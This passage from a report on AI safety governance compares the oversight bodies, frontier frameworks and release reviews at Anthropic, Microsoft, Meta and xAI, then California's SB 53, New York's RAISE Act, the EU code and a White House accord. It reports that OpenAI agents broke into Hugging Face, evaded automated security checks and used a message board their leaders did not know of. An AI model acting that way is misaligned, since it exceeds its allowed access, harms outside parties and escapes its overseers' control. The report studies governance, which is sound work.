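The Trust has used its main power, which is to appoint directors. It chose Jay Kreps, who runs the software company Confluent, in 2024, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. Both know how to run a large technology company, but neither came from AI safety research. In April 2026 Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board, and Anthropic said when announcing him that directors appointed by the Trust now made up a majority. He has taken more than 35 medicines through development and approval, so he has experience in an industry where regulators can block the sale of a product.

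The trustees also advise the board and the company's leaders. They wrote the closing commentary for Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first of a planned yearly series. In the foreword, Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, writes that she would not expect anyone to take the company's progress "on faith". Including commentary from trustees who hold no shares is a reasonable way to address that concern. It would be more convincing if the trustees published separately and could describe a decision they had opposed.

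The dropped promise to pause is the obvious test of the Trust's influence. Version 2 of the policy required the board to consult the Trust before changing the policy. If the trustees objected in February, they did not prevent the change. If they agreed, they accepted that Anthropic should no longer promise to pause. Either response could be defensible. Trustees who expect to work with a board for years may do more good by persuading it in private than by removing a director over one vote.

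There is no public case of the Trust removing a director, delaying a model or forcing a change in a risk report. OpenAI's committee has conflicts of interest, but its chair has testified under oath about two delays. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Trust was never meant to review launches, and the possibility of losing a seat may make directors more careful. But a public offering will make it harder for them to be careful. The Trust's appointees became a majority of the board only after the February change to the scaling policy. The trustees will have chosen most of the directors who approve the next change, so they will find it harder to disclaim responsibility for it.

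## Safety review and reporting at Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Microsoft, Meta and xAI signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises that governments backed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to Fortune (2025), signatories promised to disclose what their models can do and to be open about how they assess the risks. Microsoft has since published many figures about its reviews, but not how often reviewers refuse a launch. Meta issued separate safety reports with its new models in 2026. xAI finished its safety framework late, then removed the numerical limits from it.

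### What Microsoft counts

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*, the third in a yearly series, came out on 1 September 2026. It uses the same four NIST functions as Google's 2025 report and adds a separate step for release reviews.

| What Microsoft counted | Figure | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews of generative AI products and features | Nearly 2,500 | July 2025 to June 2026 |
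| Reviews of sensitive uses | Over 450 | July 2025 to June 2026 |
| Operations by its AI red team | Over 100, about 1.5 times the previous year's number | 2025 |
| Reports sent to its security response centre | Over 11,000, of which more than 600 became full AI safety or security cases | 2025 |

Microsoft considers a use of AI sensitive if it could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, seriously injure them, or restrict their human rights. More than 30 percent of its reviews of sensitive uses involved agents, and nearly 30 percent involved systems that Microsoft was building for a particular customer.

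Microsoft's account of its release reviews does not give the number of launches that reviewers refused, delayed or changed. It describes the 2,500 cases sometimes as submissions for expert guidance and sometimes as "releases". If every submission became a release, the reviewers never refused one. Microsoft does publish outcomes for problems that people report to it, and it classified 28 percent of those reports as "not a vulnerability".

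All the products in the report's case studies went into use. The most informative case is MAI-Image-1, an image generator that sometimes added children to scenes when the user had not asked for them. The team traded some usefulness for safety by making the filter stricter, which meant it would also block some harmless pictures. But the team found and fixed the problem in its own testing, so the case is weak evidence of whether a reviewer could have forced the change.

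Microsoft also describes a flaw that outside researchers found in its Copilot assistant. Attackers could use Copilot to open files without leaving an entry in the main audit log. Microsoft searched more than 90 million security logs and found no evidence that anyone had harmed customers this way. Google's 2026 report, by contrast, omitted the dispute over its late model card.

Microsoft has a commercial reason to publish this much. The company wrote in its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) that building trustworthy AI is "good for business". Its customers include hospitals and banks, which need to show their own regulators that they chose a careful supplier.

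### How Microsoft approves a frontier model

Microsoft has a separate process for the most capable models it develops. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), staff first run benchmarks of general skills such as scientific reasoning, planning and software engineering. A model that performs at the frontier then gets a deeper assessment, in which testers use extra training and tools to find the most it can do. They rate the model low, medium, high or critical for each dangerous capability.

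For example, a model rates high for cyberattacks if it meaningfully helps someone with low to medium skills carry out a highly disruptive attack. Microsoft can release the model only after safeguards have lowered the rating to medium or low. If it can't sufficiently reduce a risk, it promises to "pause development and deployment" until it can.

Microsoft published this version in February 2026, the same month that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Google had already removed its provision for pausing development. Microsoft's text is therefore stricter on pausing than either company's. But the revision also added loss of control and harmful manipulation to the list of dangerous capabilities without setting risk levels for them, so it is unclear what would trigger a pause.

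The "Executive Officers" responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision. Staff have to convince them that the safeguards are adequate and that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk. The framework does not name the officers, but they probably include Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, who together lead the company's Responsible AI Council. Scott is also executive vice president of AI, so he would have the same conflict of interest as Kaplan had at Anthropic.

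Microsoft's directors have a less direct role in the decision than OpenAI's committee. Staff regularly brief the board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee to give it "visibility", but not a veto. But the framework is also subject to Microsoft's independent internal audit, a function that Schuett could not find at any frontier developer. Microsoft does not explain in the framework whether its auditors test that the safety evaluations worked or only confirm that staff completed the paperwork.

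In August 2026, after trials with selected customers, Microsoft released a public preview of MAI-Thinking-1, its general-purpose reasoning model. The transparency report covers the model briefly, mentioning cyber misuse and agentic risks but giving no rating under the framework. The report devotes several pages to MAI-Image-1 and its successor, which pose much less catastrophic risk.

### The Deployment Safety Board and the test in India

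The framework covers models that Microsoft develops itself or retrains heavily. It seems not to cover OpenAI models that Microsoft puts into products with little retraining. Microsoft and OpenAI had created a joint Deployment Safety Board to review such models.

Microsoft said in 2023 that the two companies had set up the board's processes in 2021. They agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in another product. The board reviewed several frontier models, including GPT-4.

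Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told The New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft did not get the board's approval first, according to the NZ Herald's reprint of the story. He also said that OpenAI's safety procedures, including the board, rarely seemed to slow anything down.

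Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted at the time that Microsoft denied the claim. Microsoft later confirmed that it had used GPT-4 in India. In April 2026, based on more than 100 interviews, The New Yorker reported that OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft had gone ahead without clearance (Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*).

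Kokotajlo's account was second-hand, but Microsoft's reversal makes it much more credible. Microsoft may have considered the test an experiment rather than a release, but members of the public were using a model the board had not reviewed, which the board was meant to prevent. Microsoft could start the test without the board's agreement because it ran Bing. The public learned of the test about two years later, and only because Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, spoke up.

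It is unclear whether the board still operates. Microsoft's 2026 framework does not mention it, nor do the transparency report's sections on governance and release. The two companies may have replaced it with separate reviews. Separate reviews would avoid disputes like the one over India, but OpenAI would lose a formal way to object to how Microsoft uses its models.

### Meta's new framework and the Muse Spark releases

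Meta wrote its first Frontier AI Framework to meet the Seoul commitments. In April 2026 it published a successor, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which it described in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) as "significantly updated and more rigorous". The new framework covers catastrophic risks in three areas: chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity, and loss of control.

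Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* sets out the evidence behind the decision to launch the Muse Spark model and concludes that the remaining risk is acceptable for use "within Meta AI", the company's assistant. That limit matters because Meta can monitor its own assistant and correct its safeguards, but would lose much of that control if it let people download the model, as it did with its earlier Llama models.

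The next version, Muse Spark 1.1, reached the "high risk" threshold before Meta added safeguards, though not for loss of control. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (9 July 2026) states that several layers of safeguards reduced the risk to "moderate or lower" in every area, and that Meta therefore released the model. Meta deserves credit for publishing both ratings, because readers can see that the release depends on the safeguards working.

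The "we" in that sentence doesn't make clear who made the decision. Meta's preparedness, red-teaming, alignment and security teams tested the model, checked the safeguards and wrote the report. They may have made the decision themselves or written up one that executives made. Either way, they work for Mark Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive, who controls a majority of shareholder votes. If he wanted to release a model against their advice, Meta's directors could object, but he could replace those directors.

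### Automated reviews of Meta's products

Meta also reviews ordinary changes to Facebook, Instagram and its other products for risks such as harm to children and the spread of false information. Until 2025, people carried out almost all of these reviews. In May that year, the US broadcaster NPR reported, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90 percent of its risk assessments. An AI system would approve most changes, including new safety features and updates to Meta's algorithms, according to OPB's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (2025). This would let product developers release features faster.

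Meta replied that it would automate only "low risks", that people would still handle complex cases, and that products in the European Union would go through a separate process. The system would work from questionnaires that product teams fill out (The Decoder's *Meta plans to automate 90% of its internal risk and data protection*). Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, accused NPR of mischaracterising the plan and said that "AI is not making risk decisions" (IAPP's *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*).

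The two accounts are easier to reconcile if about 90 percent of changes really are low-risk and the system only applies rules that people wrote. The important question is then how Meta decides that a change is low-risk. A product team wants to launch and can report only the dangers it has thought of. Human reviewers were useful partly because they might think of others.

Microsoft sorts its products in a similar way. Employees answer a few factual questions, and a tool determines which safety requirements apply. Microsoft says it has added quality checks to this process. With thousands of launches a year, having experts study each one equally closely would be wasteful. Either company could test its sorting by having people re-examine a random sample of the low-risk cases and publishing the number of errors they find.

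### xAI's late framework and vanishing thresholds

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is now part of SpaceX. In February 2025 xAI (2025) published a draft framework that applied only to future models "not currently in development", and promised an update within three months. It missed that deadline, 10 May, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported, citing the watchdog group The Midas Project.

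xAI released Grok 4 in July. Fortune noted that the company had published no safety test results for it or for earlier versions of Grok. Elon Musk, xAI's founder, has called AI an existential threat since 2014 and has campaigned for stricter regulation.

xAI published the full framework (xAI (2025)) on 20 August, along with its first model card. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* calculates that the framework was six months late under the timetable for the Seoul commitments.

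The August framework did include a number outsiders could check. xAI would accept a model for release if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models lie under pressure. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objected that MASK had almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. The limit was also very loose, since a model could lie almost half the time and still pass.

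In a December version (xAI (2025)), xAI stated that the document complied with California's new transparency law and still referred to "quantitative thresholds". The version that took effect on 30 June 2026 (xAI (2026)) has no numerical thresholds but is better in some ways. It covers manipulation as well as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and it calls for tests by human experts and for judgement about how reliable each test is. Dropping the MASK limit may have been sensible because a poor number can give false reassurance.

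But xAI did not replace it with anything that outsiders can check. It promises to develop or release a model only if the risks are "acceptable". This sounds stricter than Google's framework because it also covers development. xAI also mentions "risk tiers" and safety margins, but does not define the tiers or say how large the margins are. It could therefore approve almost any model without clearly breaking its own rules.

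xAI's framework also calls exact loss-of-control scenarios "speculative and difficult to precisely specify". OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face eleven days after the framework took effect. xAI plans to test agents in closed environments and monitor them after release, which are reasonable precautions, but the framework doesn't specify any result that would make the company stop.

The governance section is two sentences long and names no person or committee. Elsewhere, xAI says it assigns "risk owners" to reduce particular risks and watch for incidents, partly by monitoring public comments on X, Musk's social network. The framework does not identify these people or mention SpaceX, so it doesn't show whether SpaceX's directors have any say in a release. In practice, responsibility rests with Musk, who controls SpaceX.

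### Company structure and choice

Some of these differences reflect the companies' businesses and structures. Microsoft sells software to other businesses and often builds on other developers' models, so its report naturally counts products and customer projects. As a long-established public company, it also already has internal auditors, whom a young laboratory would have to hire. The Deployment Safety Board arose because Microsoft and OpenAI needed a way to review models that OpenAI built and Microsoft sold.

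Founder control would make it difficult to set up an independent safety body at Meta or xAI. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in 2023, though he returned five days later. Zuckerberg and Musk have enough votes to prevent a similar attempt at their companies. But a founder can still agree to limits. Meta pays for an Oversight Board that can overrule its decisions on individual posts, and it could give outsiders a comparable say over its models.

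Founder control does not explain what the companies publish, however. Zuckerberg controlled Meta both before and after it improved its reporting, and Musk controlled xAI both when it set numerical thresholds and when it dropped them. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Meta rose from sixth place to fourth while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Meta chose to publish the "high risk" finding on Muse Spark 1.1, and xAI chose to leave its definition of acceptable risk blank. Microsoft, which has no controlling founder, could report its refused and delayed launches next year without changing how it is governed.

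## Legal duties and the White House accord

For most of the period this reference covers, a company that broke its own safety framework risked little more than criticism. California now requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. New York will do the same from January 2027, and the European Union has a code of practice with similar duties. The state laws let companies decide most of what the rules say. In September 2026 six companies also signed a voluntary accord at the White House. They promised outside audits, which neither state requires, but nobody can enforce the accord.

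### Three texts

The California Legislature acted first, with *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) copies most of SB 53's definitions. The final wording is in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

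The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", meaning roughly that they could do serious harm on a large scale. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a company can show that it meets those duties. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must still comply with the act in some other way.

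| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; the heaviest duties fall on those with revenue above $500 million | The same developers, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Signatories whose models carry systemic risk |
| What they publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | The same | Summaries of the framework and model reports, if needed to assess or reduce risk |
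| What they send to officials | Summaries of risk from internal use, normally every three months | The same, plus a filing on ownership every two years | The full framework and a full report on each model |
| Internal governance | The framework describes it; staff warnings go to directors every quarter | The framework describes it in detail | Named responsibility for oversight, management, monitoring and assurance |
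| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation against staff who handle safety risks; an anonymous channel | No provision | Non-retaliation is one sign of a "healthy risk culture" |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | None in the code; the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows fines of 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
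| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 | Final since July 2025 |
| Text | California Legislature | New York State Senate | Samwald and colleagues |

### What changes for the companies

Under SB 53, a large developer has to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, outside assessments, internal governance and the risk that a model gets around its overseers. But the company only has to describe how it "approaches" each one, while New York's law requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. Neither law sets a level of danger at which a company must stop, so a company can comply by writing a weak framework and following it.

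A company can also weaken a strong framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law allows changes such as Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause, which the company announced and defended in public. The duty to give reasons is still useful because it would also apply to changes such as Google's removal of its pause provision.

The rule on timing is stricter. A large developer must publish its report, with a summary of its risk assessments and their results, by the day it makes a new frontier model available to others. In 2025, people used a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro for about three weeks before Google published a model card. Such a delay would probably be illegal now for a model above the threshold, unless the company could show that it released the preview mainly to develop or evaluate the model.

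California and New York let companies remove trade secrets and sensitive security details from what they publish, but companies must explain what kind of material they removed and keep the full text for five years. Both states also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. It isn't clear how a court would treat a statement that is literally true but leaves out the company's doubts, such as Anthropic's public statement in August that its speed-up from AI was "not yet" a factor of two.

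European officials should learn much more than Californian officials, but the European public may learn less than the public in California. Signatories give the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, their whole framework within five business days of confirming it. They also submit a report on each model by the time it goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office thinks they are acting in good faith. They may redact the model report only where national security law requires it. The public gets a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk.

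### Directors and whistleblowers

Only the EU code goes into detail about who should oversee whom. Its four responsibilities closely follow the Three Lines Model. A signatory can satisfy this part of the code by assigning oversight to a board committee or another independent body, and risk management to the executives who run research or products. A different executive, who must not also be responsible for research or product development, monitors the risks. Someone such as a head of internal audit, with a supporting team, tells the board or independent body whether these arrangements work.

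Anthropic's chief science officer became its Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024. That arrangement would not fit this template if he were the monitoring executive. But the template is optional, and a company can divide the work differently to suit its structure. The code mentions internal auditors only "if available".

California requires less structure but makes companies pass some safety information to their leaders. A large developer must have a channel for safety staff to report dangers anonymously, and must give whoever made a report monthly updates. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with officers and directors, except anyone a report accuses. In early July 2026, OpenAI's leaders did not know about the message board its agents were using. A rule like this could bring such a fact to the directors, but only if an employee recognised it as a danger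 and used the channel, and even then the directors might not hear for three months.

The protection against retaliation covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on a product team may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. It protects reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with power to investigate, but not to outside evaluators or journalists. Tomek Korbak, who said OpenAI had fired him over how he communicated with METR, would have trouble using this section unless he had also raised a danger with one of the covered recipients.

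The law strongly protects employees who qualify. If they show that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. New York has no similar protection. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, earlier drafts of the act included whistleblower protection and third-party audits, but the final version has neither.

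Neither state law will have much effect on military use. Both exclude "lawful activity of the federal government" from their definition of catastrophic risk, and SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. A company that lets the Pentagon use its model for any lawful purpose has therefore agreed to uses that these laws largely do not cover.

### Which incidents count

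In California and New York, a critical safety incident is one of four things:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true. This means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model and somebody dies or is injured.
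- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour do not count.

This bar is so high that the Hugging Face breach might not meet it. Nobody was hurt and there is no sign of damage near $1 billion, so only the fourth definition could apply. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that agents evaded automated security checks at both companies. OpenAI had set them a hacking test, not a test of whether they would deceive OpenAI. OpenAI could still argue that the episode did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe.

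The European code lists "a serious cybersecurity breach" and sets a five-day deadline for reporting it. OpenAI connected its agents to the breach on 20 July. If all three texts had applied, New York's deadline would have fallen on 23 July, Europe's on 25 July and California's on 4 August. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, so none would have sped up its first disclosure, though they might have made it more complete. A European report must describe the chain of events that led to the incident, and later reports must include a root cause analysis. OpenAI's July announcement left out the May and June warnings.

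New York's deadline can also start when a company learns enough facts to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. This could matter in a case like OpenAI's, where staff had seen several warnings but nobody had put them together. A company could not delay the deadline by failing to draw an obvious conclusion, though someone would have to judge afterwards whether the conclusion had been obvious.

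The law firm Latham & Watkins points out in *EU AI Act* that the European code leaves open the criteria for reporting a serious incident. California exempts incident reports from its public records law. Its Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, will produce a yearly summary from January 2027, without company names. Outsiders therefore can't use the state's records to check whether OpenAI reported the breach.

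### Models that never reach the market

The Next Web identified a larger problem in Europe. The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents applies once a company places a model on the market, but the main model in the breach was an internal one that OpenAI never released.

The code itself applies earlier, since signatories accept that they should assess risks during development and promise lighter tests at set points throughout a model's life. This works for a model the company plans to release to customers, because the company will eventually have to report on it and will want its records in order. A research model that stays inside the company has no such reporting date. Under The Next Web's reading, a company could train a very capable model, use it for a year to write code and run experiments, and never have to report on it to the AI Office.

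The AI Office might still learn of an internal incident in two ways. First, the duty to report might apply through GPT-5.6 Sol, the second model in the breach, if OpenAI had already placed it on the European market. Second, signatories must update the report on a released model after a serious incident or near miss involving "a similar model", which could include an internal prototype. But the company would be the first to judge whether the prototype was similar, and the AI Office might not know that the prototype existed.

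California and New York handle internal models better. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model of the required size, before anyone outside can use it. Its framework has to cover the risks of internal use, and the summaries it sends the state, every three months by default, cover only those risks. The incident report form includes a question about whether the model was in internal use. In California, a developer can choose another "reasonable" schedule for the summaries on its own, but in New York the state has to agree to it.

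The gap matters more as companies rely on unreleased models. A law that applies only after a product launch would cover neither the attack on Hugging Face nor the internal risks that most worried Anthropic in August.

### The 10^26 threshold

SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to "frontier models", which they define by the computing power used to train them. The threshold is 10^26 operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer.

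On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in the company's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with less computing power than that. He added that public estimates of the computing power behind Claude models had typically been too high.

If Kaplan counted operations as the laws do, most of Anthropic's new models this year were not frontier models in the legal sense. For those models, Anthropic did not have to publish a report at launch, include them in its framework, send summaries of their internal risks or report incidents. California only "encouraged" it to report incidents with smaller models. Anthropic publishes system cards and risk reports anyway, but for these models it does so voluntarily and could scale back without breaking the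 law.

Some of SB 53 would still apply to models below its compute threshold. A company that has trained even one model above the threshold remains a frontier developer, and the whistleblower section covers dangers from its models of any size. An employee could therefore be protected when reporting a danger that the company itself has no duty to report.

The problem will grow if methods keep improving. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a certain level of hacking ability takes 3 × 10^26 operations in the first year and that better methods halve the requirement annually. It would take 1.5 × 10^26 in the second year and 0.75 × 10^26 in the third, when the law would no longer cover a model just as dangerous as the first. A company could also train a small model on a large one's answers, and the laws do not clearly count the large model's training towards the small one's total.

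A threshold based on computing power lets a developer calculate before training whether the law will apply, and it spares universities and small companies that could not afford that much computing. A threshold based on ability would track the danger more closely, but a developer might not know until after training whether the law applied, and the answer would depend on its own tests. Outsiders cannot easily measure either one. Kaplan's remark suggests that public estimates have often been wrong about which Claude models the law covers.

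California's legislators expected the threshold to become outdated. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition so that it covers models at the frontier. It must consider how simple a new definition would be and whether outsiders could verify it. The department can't change the law itself, so the legislature would probably have to vote on a new threshold.

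The AI Act, as adopted, presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. A Claude model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would thus fall outside both state laws but probably still be covered by the AI Act. Although its threshold is better, the AI Act covers internal models less well than the state laws do. An efficient model that a company keeps for internal use could fall outside both the American and European rules.

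### Lawsuits and the FTC's investigation

No fine under SB 53 is publicly known. The closest thing to enforcement is California's November lawsuit against OpenAI. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53.

Several of its allegations nevertheless resemble violations of SB 53. According to the complaint, OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public about how well it monitored its tests. The older laws may be easier to use because they do not require the state to prove how much computing power went into an internal prototype, or that an incident meets one of the four definitions.

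The complaint also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If the attorney general of OpenAI's home state had this much difficulty getting information by subpoena, a company's report on itself is unlikely to give officials a full account.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the law firm Gerstein Harrow had already filed a class action over the breach under a California law against computer fraud. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the plaintiffs also use SB 53 to argue that OpenAI cannot excuse itself by saying the agents acted autonomously. Even if the state seldom imposes a fine, SB 53 may matter in lawsuits like this one as evidence of what a careful developer should do.

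At the federal level, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating under its general power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. It opened the investigation in the summer of 2026 and has confirmed that it subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It sent the subpoenas on 14 October. In each one, which is more than 50 pages long, the FTC asks for marketing materials and documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy, according to an Axios source cited in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026).

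The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC wants to compare what the companies told customers with what is in their files. Outsiders have been unable to make this comparison for most of the safety bodies and reports at these companies. The FTC also does not need to consider computing thresholds, since a false claim about a small model can be as deceptive as one about a large model.

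The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October, the day the company was pitching its shares to investors. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic has warned that the investigation could be costly and force it to change how it designs its models. The FTC has not publicly accused either company of breaking the law, and such an investigation can end without a case.

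### The White House accord

Trump has opposed new AI legislation and preferred to get promises from the companies. On 29 September 2026, he signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six executives: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk, whose xAI is part of SpaceX. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. Microsoft did not sign.

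Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four commitments:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. Companies should also make sure that their models do not hack into systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
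3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls too.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this, and receives reports from the people who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors.

This is close to the structure Schuett and others had recommended, with internal audit and a direct line to directors. The accord had no dates at first. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies agreed on dates at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December.

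| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own to watch over model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Make public a plan, with dates, for its technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of directors to check that it is complying |

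The wording softened between September and December. In the accord, the internal team checks whether the controls work, which is an auditor's job. By December, the team only had to "monitor model safety", which most of these companies could say their safety staff already do. The companies also promised only to "aim" for the board meeting.

It is also odd that the auditors arrive a month before the standards they are supposed to test. This could be useful if they help expose weak drafts, but auditors should not grade rules they helped to write. Because the standards are internal, each company may set its own minimum.

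### What the accord leaves open

The accord calls for an "independent external auditor or evaluator" but doesn't specify who qualifies. An accounting firm can test controls but may not be able to tell whether a model is hiding an ability. METR has that expertise, but auditing six large companies would take far more people than it sent to Anthropic. The signers had 28 days to find an auditor or evaluator. OpenAI has already let METR and three other organisations send assessors, and might present one of these organisations as its auditor.

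Payment is another open question. METR took no fee for its work at OpenAI and Anthropic, but a commercial auditor would depend on the company for income and could lose the contract after a harsh report. The published commitments don't stop a company from hiring an auditor that also sells it consulting. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the task force may let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards. That body could decide who is fit to audit, though the audited companies would presumably have a large say in it.

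Stan points out that auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could hire one on 31 December, give it a narrow task and still be complying a year later without a report.

The four commitments promise the auditors' findings to directors but nothing to the public. Directors need candid reports, and an auditor may write more frankly for a small audience. But outsiders would then have to take the company's word that the audit took place and went well. The company could publish a short statement of who did the audit, what they could see and whether they found serious faults without revealing many secrets.

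"Independent" is also undefined for the board committee. Three members of OpenAI's committee sit on the board of the business they oversee. Google's AGI Futures Council includes both directors and managers, so Google would have to use a different body. At Meta and SpaceX, Zuckerberg and Musk can replace directors who displease them.

### Whether the accord will work

Zuckerberg argued for the accord as only a start, one that "the whole industry could come to", according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). It is fair to call it a start. The signers include xAI, whose safety framework names nobody as responsible for a release. If xAI does hire an auditor and hold a board review, that will be a bigger change than any law has so far required of it.

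The accord also covers things that the laws miss. It applies during training, so it would have covered the internal prototype that attacked Hugging Face. It has no computing threshold, so it would cover an efficient Claude model that people regard as a frontier model. It includes the outside audits that New York dropped from the RAISE Act. The companies could also agree on it within weeks, while Congress remained deadlocked. The accord's text states that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

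All this depends on the companies keeping their word. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Duball found no mechanism for enforcing it. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the danger.

The record of earlier promises supports Pascal's view. Google was late with a safety report it had promised, xAI missed its Seoul deadline, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, all without a legal penalty.

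The administration does have some leverage. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October the administration's task force told the companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". But without published rules, the task force could apply this pressure arbitrarily. One of its vice chairs is Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's memo against Anthropic when the company refused to drop its limits on military use. A company may reasonably wonder whether the task force will judge it by its safety controls or by its relations with the government.

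The accord could also make binding rules less likely, because legislators can cite it as proof that the problem is being handled. The FTC could limit that damage, since it can act against deceptive announcements without a new law. If a company announces an audit to reassure its customers and the audit never happens, the announcement might be deceptive.

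## How outsiders rate the companies' safety governance

Most outside ratings rely for now on what the companies publish, though auditors hired under the White House accord may eventually check the companies' safety claims from the inside. The French nonprofit SaferAI scores the companies' safety frameworks, the Future of Life Institute grades their safety practices more broadly, and a group of university researchers scores how much they disclose. Anthropic ranks first with both SaferAI and the institute, but it received only 34 percent from SaferAI and a C+ from the institute.

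### Scoring the safety frameworks

In SaferAI's December 2025 study, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted parts: identifying risks, deciding how much risk is acceptable and how to measure it, reducing risks, and governance.

A framework could score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent on each criterion. It scored 0 if it did not mention a practice and 10 if it only mentioned it, and tentative wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than a commitment such as "we will". One researcher scored the first three parts and another scored governance, then two more checked everything. The team published more than 100,000 words of suggestions and reasons for its scores, so a company can dispute a particular score.

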